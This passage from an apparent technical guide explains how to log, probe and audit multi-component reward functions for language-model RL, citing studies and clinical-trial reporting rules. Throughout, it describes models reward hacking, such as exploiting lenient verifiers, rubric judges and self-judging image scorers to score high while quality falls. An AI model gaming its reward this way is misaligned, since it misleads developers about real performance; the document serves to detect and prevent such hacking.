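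Once the fields are in place, NVIDIA's report gives the mean, maximum, minimum, median and standard deviation of each one. A component whose maximum is 0 never fired (unless it is a penalty, which shows up in the minimum), and one whose minimum and maximum are the same positive number is saturated. The file also breaks results down by task, with a standard deviation over each task's rollouts, which is the within-group spread. Coverage needs a separate check, because a task that crashes in every repeat is not counted as missing, and the component averages then describe only the remaining tasks.

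NVIDIA's *Metrics* describes a live counter that sorts rewards into negative, zero, partial, exactly 1 or above 1, so engineers can spot a run of zeros before it ends. Results without a numeric reward count as unscored, not as zero. The counter covers only the total reward, but it can still give a sign of a dead component. With a broken citation checker, no answer in the question-answering example could score more than 0.7, so the "exactly 1" count would stay at zero for the whole run.

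Hugging Face's *Rubrics* explains how OpenEnv, a library for building training environments, tracks reward components. OpenEnv uses "rubric" to mean any reward component, not just a checklist. Each rubric is an object that stores its latest score, and the function `named_rubrics()` lists all the rubrics in a reward. An engineer can also attach a hook, a small function that runs every time a rubric returns a score.

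The hooks are more reliable than the stored scores. One of the tutorial's examples scores a whole dataset in a loop, then prints the mean reward with each component's stored score as a breakdown. But each stored score comes from the last response that component evaluated, so the breakdown describes one response rather than the whole dataset.

Gates make this worse. OpenEnv's `Sequential` container stops at the first component that returns zero, so if the last response in the dataset fails an early check, the later components may still display scores from a previous response. A hook on each component avoids both problems because it runs only when the component does. The number of calls is then the number of rollouts that passed the gate, and the share of calls with a non-zero result is the conditional firing rate.

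Hugging Face's GRPO trainer lets an engineer log the separate components of a gated reward written as one function. The trainer passes the function a `log_metric` callable, which plots any number the function sends it, and a `log_extra` callable, which adds columns to the saved table of completions. The documentation's example uses `log_extra` to show the reference answer next to the answer that the code extracted, with "[none]" where extraction failed. A column full of "[none]" would reveal a parser fault. In distributed training, every process has to log the same set of names, so a function should log its counts even when the gate never opened.

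The other way is to pass g, c, k and b as additional reward functions with a weight of zero. The trainer then logs the mean and standard deviation of each without changing the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning, similarly trains only on a proxy built from surface features of the text, and logs the true reward and another diagnostic score at zero weight. Before training, it samples the model to get a mean and standard deviation for each surface feature. A baseline like this is useful for any component, because a firing rate of 5% could be a rise from 0% or a fall from 40%.

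PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* gives older, more general advice in its section "Rewards (beyond 'going up')". It warns that an agent may settle on whichever component is easiest to optimize, and suggests tracking statistics for each component, multiplying components instead of adding them, or reducing the weight of auxiliary components over time.

### A record for every rollout

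Averages cannot answer questions that nobody thought of before the run. Verma therefore recommends saving one line of structured text per rollout, with these fields:

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| Run, step, sample and dataset identifiers, and a hash of the prompt | Matching a rollout to a checkpoint and finding duplicates |
| The full completion | Scoring the rollout again after the reward code changes |
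| Tool calls and a digest of the results | Finding spam, invalid calls and ungrounded answers |
| Total reward and the value of each component | Finding which component the model exploited |
| Correctness, word overlap and exact match | Comparing the reward with success at the task |
| Grounding, number of queries, redundancy | Auditing behavior |
| Flags for format errors, parse errors and truncation | Finding silent failures |
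| Version of the reward code and of the parser | Interpreting old logs |

The list has no field for the gate. This does little harm for Verma's own reward, because the gate depends only on the word overlap, which is in the log. With a format or length gate, the engineer would also need to save g to be able to tell from the log why a correct answer got a total reward of zero.

Verma's sample code also shows how the log itself can fail silently. It reads the parse-error flag from the scoring function's output and substitutes "False" if the flag is missing. If the scoring function never sets the flag, the code logs every rollout as having no parse error.

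Verma suggests logging every rollout in evaluations but only a sample during training if the volume is too large. This is reasonable for the text of the completions, but firing counts take almost no space, so the engineer can keep them for every rollout. Keeping counts for only one rollout in ten would cut 256 observations to 26 and raise the upper bound on the firing rate of a component not yet seen to fire from about 1% to about 11%.

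### Behavior that changes before the reward does

Some logged values may give early warning of a collapse. While testing the four variants that normalized each component separately, Verma noticed that the number of turns per episode (the agent's search and reading steps) spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma attributes the delay to the reward measuring the outcome of an episode, so that it falls only after a loss of strategy has begun to affect answers. The book's rule of thumb is to treat a turn count above 1.5 times its baseline as a warning, save a checkpoint at once, and then lower the learning rate or tighten the limit on token updates.

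The evidence for the 15 steps is thin. Verma gives one approximate figure for four runs, most of which crashed, ran out of memory or never learned anything, so it isn't clear how many had a reward that could collapse. The book also doesn't report how often the turn count spiked without a later collapse, which determines whether the alarm is useful.

If the pattern is real, a component log would have shown it. The cost component of the search agent's reward counts searches and turns, so its raw value should have risen with the turn count. The gated contribution would have risen less, because the gate removes the cost penalty from entirely wrong answers, and an agent that is losing its strategy probably gives more of those.

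### Value decomposition and the influence metric

Researchers worked on separating reward components well before GRPO. The most developed diagnostic comes from a team mostly at Sony AI, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They worked with simulated vehicles and robots, and with algorithms that learn a value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Their method learns a separate prediction Q_k for each component and adds them up to choose actions:

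Q(s, a) = Σ_k w_k Q_k(s, a)

The influence metric asks how much the agent's next policy update would change if a component disappeared. In every state, it compares the direction in which the full value function pushes the action with the direction in which the sum of all the other components pushes it:

I_k = β ‖∇_a Q − ∇_a Q_¬k‖

Here Q_¬k is the value function without component k, and β is a step size. Since the two functions differ only by w_k Q_k, the metric equals β ‖w_k ∇_a Q_k‖, which measures how steeply the component's weighted prediction changes with the action. A component can therefore have a high value and almost no influence if the agent collects that value whatever it does. This is the continuous-action version of the saturated component.

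MacGlashan and colleagues used the method on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent learned to stand still. When they gradually raised the weight on falling from 0.01 to 1 over the run, the walker made significantly more progress in early training across ten trials. They also used the separate predictions to find a fault in a lunar-landing game. The predicted landing reward stayed flat near the end of the episode because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions.

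The influence plots for the lunar lander also showed several components that never had much influence during training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such components may be unnecessary or may need more attention. The designer can't tell from the metric alone whether to delete a component or repair it.

In its simplest form, the decomposition performed clearly worse than the standard algorithm across eight benchmark environments. It matched the standard algorithm only after changes to how it picks between two value networks and how it reconciles conflicting gradients.

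*Eureka* (2023) automated the next step, acting on the component values. A language model writes a reward function in code, the system trains a simulated robot with it, and the model then receives the curves of the individual components and rewrites the function. In a variant, a person writes the feedback. In one example, the initial reward for a humanoid runner adds forward speed, subtracts penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits, and is replaced entirely by a fixed penalty if the robot is not upright. The person asks for a revision that makes the movement resemble forward running. No component measured whether the movement looked like running, so the curves could not have prompted this request.

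People training language models still log component curves but mostly don't use the influence metric. GRPO has no value network to decompose, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between component predictions and decisions is weaker in methods that learn from observed returns. The closest substitute is the variance share. It measures how much each component contributed to the reward differences between the rollouts the model produced, whereas the influence metric also covers actions near the ones the agent took. A component that the model never triggers has a variance share of zero, and the rollouts can't show what would happen if the model did trigger it.

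### The case for a single number

Training requires one aggregate score because an update can't make the same rollout both more likely and less likely. Even GDPO, which keeps the components separate at first, adds them up before it updates the model.

Choosing between models also requires an aggregate score. Suppose an engineer compares two checkpoints on ten components, and each component is independently equally likely to favor either one. The chance that one checkpoint wins on all ten is 1 in 512. In nearly every real comparison, somebody has to decide how to trade components off, such as how much correctness to give up for brevity. Fixed weights settle that before anyone sees the results. An engineer who has only the ten separate scores can decide which ones matter after seeing them, and is likely to pick those that favor the checkpoint they already prefer.

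Separate tests also raise false alarms. If ten components are all healthy and an engineer tests each for a decline at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

assuming that the tests are independent. An engineer who repeats the tests at each of 500 training steps should expect about 250 false alarms. People learn to ignore a dashboard like that, and then it no longer protects against the real faults either. NVIDIA's guide, which exists to explain multiple rewards, advises against adding components that nobody will use when a single pass-or-fail signal captures everything that matters.

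Given these arguments, someone must fix a single number in advance and decide by it, but they can still record the components. Medicine has worked on the same problem for decades.

### Composite outcomes in clinical trials

Many clinical trials measure a composite outcome, which counts a patient as having had an event if any one of several things happened, such as death, a heart attack or a repeat operation. The reasons for using one are similar to those for using an aggregate reward. *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of the methodological literature, notes that a composite gives a trial more statistical power with fewer patients and removes the need to correct for several primary tests, but that its components differ in importance and it can mask the effect on the most important one.

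A trial of radiation inside the coronary arteries, used as an example in *Testing for heterogeneity among the components of a binary composite outcome*, shows how a composite can mask one of its components. The composite of death, heart attack or repeat treatment of the same narrowing occurred in 24.4% of treated patients and 42.1% of the placebo group (p = 0.02). Heart attacks alone were more common in treated patients, at 9.9% against 4.1% (p = 0.09). That difference could be chance, but a reader who saw only the composite would not know to investigate it.

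The problem is fairly common. *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials* examined 91 trials from 2019 and 2020 whose composite outcome included death from any cause. In 23 of them, the effect on the composite differed from the effect on mortality at the 5% significance level, and in six of these the two effects were in opposite directions. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences among 91 trials, so most of the 23 are probably real.

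In *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, Ferreira-González, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues (2007) found that the components of a composite end point often differ greatly in importance to patients and in how much the treatment affects them. The less important components tended to have more events and larger effects, which they concluded can give a misleading impression of the treatment. Verma's search agent failed in a similar way, when easy points for grounding and economy raised its score while its accuracy fell.

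*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main standard for reporting randomized trials, asks researchers to name the primary outcome explicitly. They must specify it in advance, and it should be the outcome that matters most to patients and other stakeholders. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the counterpart for trial protocols, recommends designating one primary outcome, because having several invites selective reporting and conflicting interpretations.

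The other rule is to report each component. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* encourages researchers to give the treatment effect on each one separately, preferably in the main text rather than an appendix. The 2022 CONSORT extension on outcomes also calls for reporting all components, according to *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*.

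A rule on paper doesn't guarantee the practice. That same review found complete reporting of the components in only 65% of the critical-care trials it covered. Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, had earlier examined 40 trials published in 2008, which combined a median of three components. A later review, *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, summarizes what they found:

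- 24 of the 40 trials reported estimates for both the composite and its components.
- 13 described the composite differently in different parts of the paper.
- Four constructed a new composite after the fact, and in three of those the new composite was statistically significant where the planned one was not.
- Of 16 trials with a significant composite, 11 had an abstract that falsely implied an effect on the most important component.

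The third finding also applies to training. An engineer who adjusts the weights after a disappointing run and then reports the new aggregate score has also built a composite after seeing results. Recording the reward code version with every score, as Verma does, at least makes the change visible.

The trial rules carry over with one adjustment. A treatment doesn't adapt to the outcome researchers chose, but a model trains on its reward, so the reward is a poor primary measure of success and a held-out metric is better. For the question-answering model, the engineer could decide before the run to select checkpoints by the share of held-out questions with a valid and correct answer. Of the two models that tied at a reward of 0.432, the one with the broken citation checker would then score higher, 57% to 38%. The report would list the firing counts directly beneath, including zero supported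 citations in all the valid answers. That zero is a reason to examine the checker before trusting either model's figure. If the engineer also cares about citations, the primary measure has to include them from the start.

Under this arrangement a component can trigger an investigation but can't overturn the choice of model by itself, which makes the false-alarm objection much weaker. The engineer can also reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold. Testing each of ten components for a decline at the 0.5% level keeps the chance of any false alarm in one round of tests below 5%. Detecting a dead component doesn't require such a test if the engineer knows roughly how often it should fire. A component with a true conditional rate of 10% has a 6% chance of never firing in 26 open-gate rollouts, but only about a two-in-a-trillion chance of never firing in 256.

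## Testing the reward function on responses of known quality

An engineer can test whether the citation checker fires at all by scoring one handwritten answer with a good citation. To test the whole reward function, the engineer can use a graded probe set, which is a fixed collection of responses of known and differing quality. The engineer scores these responses before training and compares the results with the scores they should get.

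### Building the set

1. Write several responses to one prompt, from perfect to useless.
2. For each component and gate, include a pair of responses that differ only in the property it measures.
3. Write down the expected value of every component for every response before running any code.
4. Send the responses along the same path as training data, without updating a model.
5. Compare the results with the expected values, first component by component, then as totals, then as a ranking.

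*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use professional engineering software, applies step 3 strictly. The task authors label test submissions from the task requirements before the verifier runs, and a second annotator reviews the labels independently of the verifier's output. This order matters because an engineer who sees a score first can usually find a reason to agree with it.

For the question about the Suez Canal, with R = g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b), five probes are enough to start with:

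| Probe | g | c | k | b | Expected total | Total with a dead citation checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1869", short, with an encyclopedia entry that confirms it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B: the same without the citation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C: "1859", short, with a page that gives 1859 as the opening year | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D: A with the answer block left open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
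| E: A padded past the length limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

To write probe C, the engineer has to decide what k measures. Here, a cited source has to support the answer, so C must cite a page that contains the wrong year, and the engineer may have to write that page. If C cited the correct encyclopedia entry instead, k should be 0 and the expected total would be 0.1.

A test that only checks whether a good response beats a bad one would miss the dead citation checker, because A scores 0.7 and D scores 0. A also still beats C and E, and eight of the ten pairs among the five probes come out in the right order. The other two pairs both involve B, which now ties with A and overtakes E, so a short answer without evidence beats a long one with evidence. A and B differ only in the citation, so their tie points to the citation checker.

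Other faults produce ties too:

| Fault | Probes that tie | Score of both |
|---|---|---|
| Citation checker always returns 0 | A and B | 0.7 |
| Citation checker always returns 1 | A and B | 1.0 |
| Correctness always returns 0 | A and C | 0.4 |
| Correctness always returns 1 | A and C | 1.0 |
| Length check always returns 0 | A and E | 0.9 |
| Length check always returns 1 | A and E | 1.0 |
| Gate never closes | A and D | 1.0 |
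| Gate never opens | All five | 0 |

Testing only a perfect answer, with an expected total of 1.0, would reveal every component that is stuck at zero. It would miss every component that is stuck at one, because a perfect answer should score one on each component anyway.

### Which responses to include

The five probes cannot catch a checker that handles one form of a correct response and fails on another. For instance, if the citation in A is a web link, a checker that accepts only links gives every probe its expected score.

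Checkers can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A probe set containing only wrong answers would have revealed no errors in the rule-based checker. The type of checker doesn't reliably predict which error is more common, since one trained reward model in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

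So the set needs correct responses in several forms and wrong responses of several kinds. *EngiWorld* tested its verifiers with 96 reference solutions and 85 alternative solutions. All of them passed, though the reference solutions needed some review and repair first. The verifiers also rejected the defective submissions, which were empty deliveries and reports that stated results without the files behind them. These defective submissions are easy cases, closer to D than to C, and a verifier that rejects an empty folder may still accept a design with one wrong dimension. *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds training environments for scientific agents, has a stricter requirement that the evaluation script accept the reference answer and reject "representative materially incorrect answers".

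Released verifiers can fail such a test. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports that the verifiers for MathConstruct, a set of problems that ask for a mathematical object with stated properties, accepted all 127 invalid constructions in one test.

Some probes should be degenerate, since training can produce responses that no person would bother to write. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon, and a study in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. It takes a minute to add probes such as an empty string, a single punctuation mark and an opening phrase with nothing after it.

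A response cut off in mid-reasoning is another useful probe. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation in which the model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before it reached the boxed answer, and a fallback rule took a number from the middle of the working. The rule found a number in nearly every response, which made it look reliable. The book's replacement code returns nothing unless the response contains exactly one box, so a correct solution that also boxes an intermediate result counts as unanswered. An engineer who includes such a solution in the probe set has to decide whether the reward should treat it that way.

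Automatic generation can supply test cases that nobody thought of. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers before training by feeding them large numbers of machine-made variations. It also recommends comparing a permissive version of the verifier with a strict one, so that a person reads only the cases on which they disagree. In experiments on mathematics, tool calls and code, simple search and optimisation methods exploited the bugs to produce outputs with high reward and low correctness. These experiments took place in controlled settings, so they show that the bugs can be exploited but not how often a language model would find them during training.

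### When the expected value is wrong

A failed probe can mean that the probe is mislabeled, and labeling is hard even for outputs that look like clear failures. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests had gaps. It examined 2,821 outputs that the training tests had rewarded but a fuller set of tests had rejected, to see how many were wrong. The share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% under an early version of the judging rules to 59.91%, and finally to 47.57%. The rest had other explanations, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid test inputs, and differences in convention.

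Reference answers can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which studies coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects found while building and auditing its verifiers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In one case, three models produced identical figures that contradicted the reference, and the reference contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, four candidates agreed on a result that contradicted the reference, but the reference was right. The program that produced the answer and the one that graded it measured area differently. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to investigate a probe, but is not enough to justify changing its label.

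*POSEIDON* has three auditors with doctoral-level experience review each environment. During the main review, they don't see the automatic verifier's decision. They can answer pass, fail or uncertain, and "uncertain" does not count as a pass. A small team can easily copy that last rule by leaving out any probe whose expected value its members can't agree on.

### Editing answers when there is no exact score

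An engineer can state each expected total to one decimal place in the citation example, but not when a language model judges an answer against a checklist of thirty items. The engineer can still predict which changes to the answer should affect the score, and roughly how large those effects should be relative to each other.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a medical reward that was a weighted sum over a checklist, with a language model deciding whether an answer met each item. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each answer in one specific way, and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. They also scored the same edits with two other ways of combining the checklist items. One gives credit for a group of items only if the answer meets all of them. The other, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as a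 single description and adds conditions under which the whole group fails.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | Rewritten groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
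| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control that should not change the reward, so its effect of about one point indicates how much the reward moves for reasons unrelated to quality. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7). Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than rewording did. If the two effects add, an answer that omits the key recommendation but mentions one more medical term would score about six points higher than the original. This fits the training results, in which the trained model scored higher on the checklist and lower on criteria that physicians had written separately.

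The deletion result is harder to interpret than the naming result. Removing a recommendation can lower the score only if the original answer had earned points for it, and an untrained model's answers may often have missed the relevant items. The score fell only slightly under all three rewards, which would fit that explanation. Starting from answers that the judge gives full marks, as the citation probes do, would show whether it is right.

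The researchers also chose edits that mirror what trained models do. The test shows that the incentive was visible in the reward before training, but not that a team unfamiliar with trained models' behavior would have picked the right edits.

The same study repeated two of the edits in other fields. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science, where 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged. Adding correct material that no criterion required raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine, so both rewards still favored longer answers. An engineer who tried only the first edit would have missed this problem in the science reward.

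### Proving an order by algebra

When a reward is a formula with known ranges, an engineer can prove that certain responses will always outscore others. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, do this for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing a small program for each subproblem. With their weights filled in, the reward is

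R = M [0.10 + 0.15S + G(0.50E + 0.75U + 0.50P + 0.05D) + 1.50Y + 0.75B]

M is 1 if the output has valid tags and 0 otherwise. S scores the program's interface, E its execution, U and P two kinds of tests, and D consistency between subproblems, each from 0 to 1. Y is 1 if the final answer is right, and B is 1 if the program's output matches the answer the model reports. The gate G is 1 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

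The best possible wrong answer has every other component at its maximum:

0.25 + 0.25 × 1.80 + 0.75 = 1.45

The worst correct answer with valid tags has nothing else right:

0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60

Any correct answer with valid tags scores higher than any wrong one, but only while the gate lets through less than a third of the credit for wrong answers. Without the gate, a wrong answer could score 2.80.

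Liu and Xie point out that the guarantee covers only total rewards. Their method also rewards each subproblem separately, and those rewards can be higher in a wrong solution than in a correct one. By their formula, a flawless subproblem in a wrong solution can earn about 0.96, while a failed one in a correct solution can earn as little as 0.75. This is probably desirable, since separate rewards are meant to credit the good parts of a bad solution.

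An algebraic proof can't replace probes because it assumes the detectors work. In the citation example, a valid correct answer scores at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.4, so the right order is guaranteed. If the citation checker stops working, the best wrong answer falls to 0.1 and the guarantee holds by a wider margin. The proof would also hold if the answer checker marked right answers wrong, because Y in the formula is whatever the code returns. Liu and Xie test their answer checker separately, by confirming that reference programs pass the tests and deliberately faulty variants fail.

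### Earlier methods for comparing reward functions

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing agents had already looked for ways to judge a reward function without having to train on it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best-known method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions, such as one a system has learned and one its designer trusts.

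Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because different rewards can favor the same behavior. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which behavior is best, and neither does potential shaping, a kind of bonus for reaching promising states that cancels out over an episode. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, EPIC first converts both functions into a standard form without shaping and then computes the Pearson distance between them:

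distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so 0 means that the functions are equivalent and 1 that they are opposites.

Applying the second step to the five citation probes gives a correlation of 0.92 between the expected totals and the totals with the dead checker, a distance of 0.20. A reader would probably take 0.92 as a good result, although 30% of the reward is missing. Like an aggregate score, a single similarity figure can hide a dead component that is obvious from the tie between A and B.

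Later work found weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the conversion step evaluates learned rewards in situations outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proved that EPIC is not sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on one reward will lose little of the reward available under the other. The 2020 paper had proved a bound on such losses, but according to *STARC* it bounds them relative to the wrong quantity. EPIC also needs a trusted second reward function. Most language-model teams don't have one, but they can label a few dozen responses.

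### A probe set frozen during training

A reward function made only of fixed code needs a new test only when someone changes the code or the software around it, but a learned judge can change during training. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied an extreme case in which one model both generates and scores images. The score is how strongly the model answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches the prompt. Because the generator and the judge share weights, each update to the generator can also change the judge.

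Before reinforcement learning began, Chen and Pan built a probe of 300 triples, each containing a prompt, an image that satisfies it and an image that violates it. They scored the same set at every checkpoint and never used it as a source of reward. If the images had changed between checkpoints, a drop in the score could have meant either that the judge had got worse or that the images had become harder to tell apart. The judge might also have learned to rank those 300 pairs while getting worse at judging other images if the probe had been part of the training reward.

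The measure was the probability that the judge scores the good image above the bad one, where 0.5 is chance. It started at 0.812, so the judge already got roughly one pair in five wrong. In five training runs with shared weights, it fell to between 0.610 and 0.669, with a median of 0.630. The judge did worst on near misses, images that matched the prompt only weakly, where the median was 0.585. During the same runs, the model's own scores for its images went up. The probe therefore showed damage to the judge that the reward could not show.

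For comparison, Chen and Pan trained the same model against a judge with fixed weights. The judge's probe result stayed at 0.812 because neither the judge nor the probe changed. But the images got worse, scoring 7.6 points lower on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts. The judge's rank correlation with three independent scoring models, measured on the generator's current images, fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

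So a probe set can give the same good result throughout training while the model learns to exploit the reward. The images that the judge wrongly rewarded were still typical of the original model by the team's likelihood measure, but they contained errors such as a van in place of a truck.

### Outputs that no one wrote by hand

Handwritten probes test only for faults their writers thought of, but a model can learn to exploit others during training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, while the outputs a verifier scores during training keep changing. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They conclude that fixed tests may understate how often a model in training earns reward for wrong answers, though they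 say nobody has measured this directly.

A reward can also pass every probe and still give the model nothing to learn from. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained a model to write tasks, using a small classifier as the reward. The researchers found that a classifier could be accurate on held-out examples but still give nearly the same reward to every task the model currently produced. Before training starts, they therefore measure how much the reward varies on a sample of the model's tasks. *What Broke & Why* describes the simplest case, a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard. That reward function would have passed a probe set, since a correct answer would have scored. The book now recommends checking that early groups contain both successes and failures, and deciding before launch when to stop a run if they don't.

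Before training, an engineer should score a sample of the model's own outputs alongside the handwritten probes. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) went further and replaced a handwritten test suite with real outputs. Its verifiers, written by another language model, check whether a proposed counterexample really disproves a mathematical statement. One of the paper's authors, who has graduate training in the field, judged 177 model outputs. Of the 101 that the verifiers had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid. That is good agreement, but with two errors among 101 accepted outputs, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 7%. Such a sample also contains only what the models already do, so it can miss an exploit that a later model will find.

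### When to refresh probes and when to freeze them

Testing a reward function requires two sets of probes. A frozen set detects changes in the reward function, so it has to stay the same. An engineer should run it whenever someone edits the reward code, updates a library or switches to a new version of the judge model, and at regular checkpoints if training can alter the judge. A refreshed set, drawn from recent rollouts, detects changes in the model's behavior that the frozen set doesn't cover.

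Refreshing the probes makes sense when the total rises and the held-out metric doesn't, when a component's firing rate jumps, or when outputs become much longer or shorter than any existing probe. Teams can also refresh them on a schedule. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers audited their training every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time across 147 environments. They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that one constant answer could earn that score on any task. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt what the model had submitted and checked what it did. Both checks are efficient ways to choose new probes, because exploits tend to collect at the top of the reward range or at a single repeated value.

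The labels for new probes must come from somewhere other than the reward under test. Every 2,000 training steps, Chen and Pan updated their otherwise fixed judge on the model's current images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels. Each update restored some agreement with the independent scorers, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. An engineer who fills in expected values by running the reward function on new rollouts makes the same mistake, and the resulting probes will pass no matter how bad the reward is.

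Once someone has independently labeled a new probe, it can join the frozen set under a new version number. The engineer should report results for the old and new probes separately, because new probes usually come from cases that the reward got wrong, so adding them lowers the pass rate even when the reward function hasn't changed. If the log contains the full text of each rollout, the engineer can rescore rollouts from earlier checkpoints with the repaired reward to find out when the model began to use the exploit.

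## Rubric rewards judged criterion by criterion

A program cannot check whether medical advice or an essay is good, because such tasks have no single right answer. Many teams therefore attach a rubric to each prompt, often with twenty or thirty criteria, and use a language model as the verifier. The verifier returns a yes or no for each criterion, so the reward is already split into components that an engineer can log without writing extra code.

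*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual way to turn the verdicts into a reward, a normalised weighted sum:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here s_k is 1 if the verifier decides that the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with ten criteria on the same scale as one with thirty. This division doesn't change a GRPO update, because all the rollouts in a group share the same rubric and so the same divisor. The paper also describes an alternative: the verifier reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score.

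Rubric criteria are harder to monitor than the components of the question-answering example. A criterion such as "asks how old the baby is" usually belongs to a single prompt. If the model writes 16 rollouts for that prompt and none meets the criterion, the 95% upper bound on the criterion's firing rate is still 17%. Engineers therefore have to pool criteria by type, and they also need a way to check whether the judge's verdicts are right.

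### Checking the verdicts against a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at Scale AI on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. They did one run in each field with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses against the same rubrics. Training did not use the panel's verdicts.

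On the untrained model's responses, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it mostly erred by giving undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of all its verdicts and wrongly refused it in 4.4%.

To follow such errors through training, the team defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they compared the verdicts on 300 test prompts with those from the previous checkpoint:

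exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

N is 1 if the verifier credits a criterion at the current checkpoint but didn't at the last one. J is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points in two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak verifier.

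A rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. The model writes a new response at each checkpoint, so a chance error by the verifier can make a criterion look newly learned when it wasn't. But the rate can also rise because real improvement slows, which makes chance errors a larger share of the new credits, so an outside measure helps. On HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the gain, but these scores give about 20%.) The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

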